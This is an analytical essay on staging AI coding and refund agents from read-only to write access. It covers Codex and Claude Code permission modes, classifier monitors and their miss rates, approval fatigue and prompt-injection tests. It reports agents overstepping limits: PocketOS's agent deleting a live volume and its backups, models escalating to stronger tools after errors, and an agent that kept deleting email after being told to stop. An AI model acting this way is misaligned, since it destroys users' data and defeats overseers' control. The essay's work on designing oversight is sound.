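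*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advice a tool would give. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within the available resources, those resources include the AI. For example, if the refund shop asked its assistant for the cheapest way to clear a backlog of 10,000 requests, the assistant might truthfully recommend giving it the payment credential. The advice wouldn't be manipulative, and a manager with a backlog might well agree.

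Customers have mostly behaved as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the labs are trying to make their AIs more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. But the models fit Karnofsky's picture fairly well, since they gained much of their general ability by predicting stored text. Developers later turned them into agents by giving them tools.

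In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that advanced AI will be a single mind pursuing its goals, and describes it instead as a range of services. As Branwen describes this opposing view, tools for narrow tasks will win economically despite the benefits of agency. That seems most plausible for jobs where the customer needs little more than the answer, such as translation or reading a scan.

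Branwen's proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes, as he acknowledges, that the agent has learned when not to act. PocketOS's agent could have stopped and reported the mismatched credential but didn't, so a tool that could only report it would have done better. AlphaGo played its games inside a computer, where a bad move did no harm, so its example doesn't show that an AI has to act on live systems to learn. Developers can let a model practice extensively in simulations and offline copies and still give it read-only access when it works for a customer.

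The argument about speed is harder to answer. Review benefits the refund shop mostly by catching one rare, disastrous error. A rival that dismisses its clerks saves the $5,000 immediately, pays refunds faster and may go a year without such an error. By then it could have taken many of the careful shop's customers. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, though he expects the competitive pressure to remain. An insurer that charged more for unreviewed payments would reduce that pressure, because the rival would have to pay for the risk before the first disaster.

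## Coding agents: moving from read to write access in stages

Branwen compares tools with agents but leaves out the arrangements in between, several of which coding agents offer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both read a programmer's files, write code and run commands. The programmer sets how much the agent may do without asking and can change the setting from one task to the next. This makes staged escalation possible, in which an agent starts with read-only access and gains write permissions step by step as evidence accumulates.

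### The levels in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox mode limits what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox. On a Mac, for example, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, a security feature of macOS. If a command tries to write outside the permitted folder, macOS blocks the write, regardless of why the model issued the command.

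Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's permission modes, which mainly determine whether the program asks the user before acting. The program enforces the modes, and according to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt don't change what it allows. The table shows the levels without the operating-system sandbox that users can switch on for shell commands.

| Level | What the agent can do without asking the user | What enforces the limit |
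|---|---|---|
| Codex, read-only | Read files | The operating system |
| Codex, workspace-write | Edit files and run commands in one folder, without network access | The operating system |
| Codex, workspace-write with auto-review | The same, plus whatever a second model approves | The operating system, and the second model for requests to go further |
| Codex, full access | Anything the user's account can do | Only the model's training |
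| Claude Code, plan | Read files, explore with commands and write a plan | The program, usually with a second model reviewing commands |
| Claude Code, manual | Read files in the working folder and run read-only commands | The program |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Edit, move and delete files in the working folder | The program |
| Claude Code, auto | Edit files in the working folder, plus whatever a second model approves | The program and the second model |
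| Claude Code, don't ask | Read, and take actions the user has approved in advance; the program refuses the rest | The program |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Almost anything | The user's own rules and a few checks on destructive deletions |

Auto mode is now the usual starting point in Claude Code. Codex recommends an access level based on how easily the user could undo a mistake: workspace-write for a folder under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and read-only for any other folder. Unlike PocketOS's backups, the directory that holds the file history is protected. Codex keeps it read-only even in a writable folder, so an agent that ruins the code can't also ruin the means of restoring it.

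Codex also blocks network access for commands by default, so PocketOS's agent would have had to ask permission before sending its deletion request. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, a beta feature, that can make a project writable while hiding files whose names end in .env, where programmers often keep credentials. Hiding those files would have protected Crane's token only if it was in one of them.

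Claude Code's permission prompts control whether a command starts but not what it does afterwards. If the user approves a test script, everything in the script runs. Claude Code has a check for commands that would delete a home directory or another critical folder, but it covers only rm and rmdir, and other approved commands can delete the same folders. The filters in database connectors had the same weakness.

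Plan mode has an exception that users could easily miss. If someone starts a terminal session with the option of bypassing permissions, Claude Code doesn't block edits during planning. The model is still instructed not to edit, but an edit it attempts goes through.

An agent can work unattended without full access. Codex users can turn off approval prompts at any sandbox level, and Claude Code's "don't ask" mode refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. A company can therefore have an agent with read-only access inspect code overnight, with nobody available to respond to prompts.

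### Permission for a single task

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises companies to give each agent a stable identity with minimal permissions and to add more only for a specific task. The agent gets a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for one action, then automatically returns to its baseline permissions when the task ends. Read and write access have separate roles, so an agent that investigates a fault doesn't permanently hold permission to repair it. Deletions, exports and changes to permissions need further approval.

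Microsoft wants to prevent the common problem of agents gradually gaining more access than they need. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job seems to need only reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants more access than the new job needs and never reviews it. Temporary access without an expiry date creates the same problem.

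The refund shop could let its assistant refund up to $40 on one order within ten minutes. Claude Code's auto mode lets users give similarly narrow permission in conversation. If its second model blocks a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, the user can lift the block by naming the action and the branch it affects. "You can force-push" isn't specific enough, and the approval normally covers only the action the user named.

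While a permission is active, its scope matters more than its expiry time. An expiry time protects against a token that somebody forgets in a file, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and no useful time limit is that short. Limiting the token to staging would have prevented the deletion.

Surapani and colleagues want each tool call to be authorised separately, instead of giving the agent broad trust at the start. This is the strictest arrangement, and it works well if software can decide from the order, the amount and the task. If a person has to decide, they may get hundreds of requests a day.

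Narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one. Suppose one agent at the shop may edit the returns policy and another pays refunds according to that policy. An error by the first agent can then cost as much as an error by the second, even though neither permission looks dangerous by itself. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. When the possible influence is above a threshold the company sets, Parisel counts the second agent's permissions as part of the first agent's autonomy, along with those of any agent further down the chain.

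Parisel's method maps what could happen without showing how likely it is, so a company whose agents share many files may get a long list of harmless combinations. But before granting write access, an operator should at least find out which other agents and programs will read what the agent writes.

### How many clean cases justify a step up

Suppose the shop's clerks have checked n drafts and found no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

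(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the probability of n clean drafts in a row falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately 3/n when n is large, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean drafts, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

If we assume for simplicity that review catches every error, paying without review breaks even when the expected loss per case, p × c, equals the cost of review, r, which is $0.50. The break-even error rate is therefore r/c, and it takes 3c/r clean cases to show that the assistant's error rate is lower. For the shop, that is six clean cases for every dollar an error can cost.

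| Cost of one error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10% | 30 |
| $50 | 1% | 300 |
| $500 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.0005% | 600,000 |

If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, it can collect 300 cases in a day, but collecting 600,000 would take five years. The shop would almost certainly replace the model several times before then, and one model's record is weak evidence about its successor. A few days or weeks of records can justify small, reversible actions, but a track record will rarely be long enough to justify costly, irreversible ones.

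The shop gains more by reducing the cost of an error. If it can cancel a wrong refund the same day for $5 of a clerk's time, it needs only the 30 cases in the top row. A $500 ceiling on refunds reduces the number of cases needed for the misplaced decimal point from 600,000 to 3,000.

The assistant in the earlier example would almost certainly fail even the $50 test, and it should. It makes ordinary errors in 2% of cases, so it has only about a 0.2% chance of completing 300 drafts without one.

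The number of cases needed doesn't depend much on perfect review. If clerks catch only 70% of errors, 300 drafts with no detected errors support an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.4% instead of 1%. But review that misses errors is also worth less, so the break-even rate rises to 1.4% as well, and the shop still needs 300 cases. It matters more that future requests resemble past ones, since a record from quiet months may not hold during the January returns.

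Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, with separate evidence for each class, so 10,000 correct refunds wouldn't count towards permission to close customers' accounts. Jarmak also recommends that some actions always require approval. The table supports this for the most expensive actions, because the shop could never collect enough cases to remove the approval safely.

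### What a read-only record leaves out

A clean record with read-only access may not predict how an agent behaves once it can write, because a read-only agent meets fewer obstacles. The assistant's part in a refund ends when the clerk receives the draft, but an agent that pays refunds also has to deal with problems such as a rejected credential or a payment that times out. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume after running into an obstacle of this kind, and many of the models that Yang and colleagues tested turned to more powerful tools after errors.

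The record may also overstate the agent's accuracy, because a clerk who notices a wrong amount may correct it without reporting an error. The work also changes once an agent can act, because people give it new tasks and attackers have more reason to target an assistant that can make payments.

A dry run comes closer to the real job because the agent issues the actual write request, which the system records without carrying out. The shop's assistant would call the refund tool with an order number and an amount, a clerk would settle the request separately, and the shop would compare the two. This tests the exact figures the payment system would receive, which a draft in ordinary sentences doesn't. Replit's planning mode offers less, since a discussion of a change doesn't include the command that would make it. For PocketOS, a useful dry run would have had to look up the volume and report that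 it contained live data and backups, rather than just repeat the command with its long identifier.

Dry runs have a weakness in tasks with several steps. After a simulated refund, the order still shows as not refunded, so the agent bases its next step on the wrong information. Running the agent on a copy of the system solves this, provided the agent can't reach the original. Anthropic's research model did reach the original in the case of the government form.

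A dry run also can't show what happens when a real payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The assistant may treat the payment as failed and pay again. Jarmak's remedy is to record each intended action under its own identifier before sending it. A retry then carries the same identifier, and the payment system can return the earlier result instead of paying twice. The shop can test this by cutting the connection after a payment goes through but before the confirmation arrives. Even after this test, the first real payments should be few and small.

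### How people answer the prompts

The middle levels of both products originally relied on users to read approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless.

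An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which couldn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

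Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The true catch rate could well be higher than 13.6%, but the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading that develops when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless.

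Claude Code users were more critical of plans than of individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans and only 3% of the requests. Some of those rejections were surely about style or approach rather than safety. Still, the difference is a reason to ask people about a whole plan once instead of about 50 commands in turn. The user then also needs some protection against commands that depart from the plan.

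Automatic approval has its own misses. Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages, and the figures show what Anthropic traded away:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
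|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages, as users get it | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage rechecks the actions that the first stage flags. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the PR's history.

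The classifier isn't given the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps an attacker's text from reaching the classifier. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

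OpenAI's auto-review works in a similar way. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox and, as OpenAI notes, doesn't expand the sandbox. In a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. It refused seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. This seems the better design, since the operating system restricts most actions and a model's less reliable judgement is used only for the rest.

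Perfect scores call for the same caution as the shop's clean records. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the testers repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repetitions added no information, the bound would be nearer 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model.

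Users tend to grant more freedom as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. New users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the program to their preferences. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped before their 750th session.

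Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is reasonable when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database.

### When narrow permissions backfire

Users who find the prompts intolerable often turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing every command for a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule has practically the same effect as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

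Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed the agent to start a second Codex without a sandbox or approvals. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), many people's scripts used --full-auto, an undocumented shortcut that ran Codex without approval prompts, because it was the easiest way to make the agent just run. OpenAI has since removed the shortcut.

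This is a strong argument against judging a permission system by its strictest setting. A restriction that a quarter of users switch off protects at most the other three-quarters, and the users who switch it off may be the ones who give agents the most work. The 25% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable.

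Narrow permissions can also make the agent's work worse, as in Jarmak's example of agents with too little information, so broad read access to code, logs and settings is usually worth the risk. Credentials are the main exception, but some programs can't start without a password. Codex's cloud version supplies such secrets while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

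OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which limits employees to the read-only and workspace-write levels so that nobody can switch to full access. To make these levels more convenient, the company adds employees' usual development folders to the sandbox, permits known network destinations and lets auto-review handle most of the remaining requests. If an employer forbade full access without making the permitted levels convenient, its programmers would probably look for ways around the restriction.

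### Withdrawing access

If the shop stopped reviewing refunds entirely, it would no longer learn how often the assistant is wrong, so it should keep checking a random sample. Reviewing one in 20 of 10,000 requests covers 500 cases and costs $250, compared with $5,000 for reviewing them all.

The shop can decide in advance how many errors would end the experiment. At the break-even error rate of 1%, it should expect about three $50 errors in 300 sampled cases and would see seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven would be a sensible point at which to restore full review of small refunds. For an action that can cost $100,000, one error is enough to restore full review. Because the shop judges each class of action on its own evidence, the assistant can keep its permission to add notes to an order after a failure with refunds, unless the same cause could also produce errors in the notes.

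Access should also lapse when the evidence for it no longer applies. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially, and regular reviews to remove unused permissions. A new model, a new connector or a rewritten prompt can make the old record a poor guide to how the agent will perform. After such a change, the shop could go back to dry runs for the first 300 cases, about a day's volume.

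Repeated attempts at forbidden actions are another reason for a person to step in. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems of the company using it, but a person has to review the blocks to confirm that. In unattended runs, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Codex's auto-review stops the run after repeated refusals. That seems safer, because if a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent tries ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 84%, assuming the misses are independent.

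Withdrawing access has to take effect immediately, including on agents that are already running. Telling an agent to stop isn't enough. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. A change in software settings can also fail to reach running agents. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.251, an administrator could turn off auto mode for the whole company, but sessions already in that mode kept it until they ended.

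Microsoft therefore advises companies to practise disabling an agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing common mistakes, just as they test any other feature. The practice should include cutting an agent off halfway through a task. If the shop's assistant loses its access after paying 40 of 100 refunds, the clerks need a reliable list of the 40 customers it has already paid.
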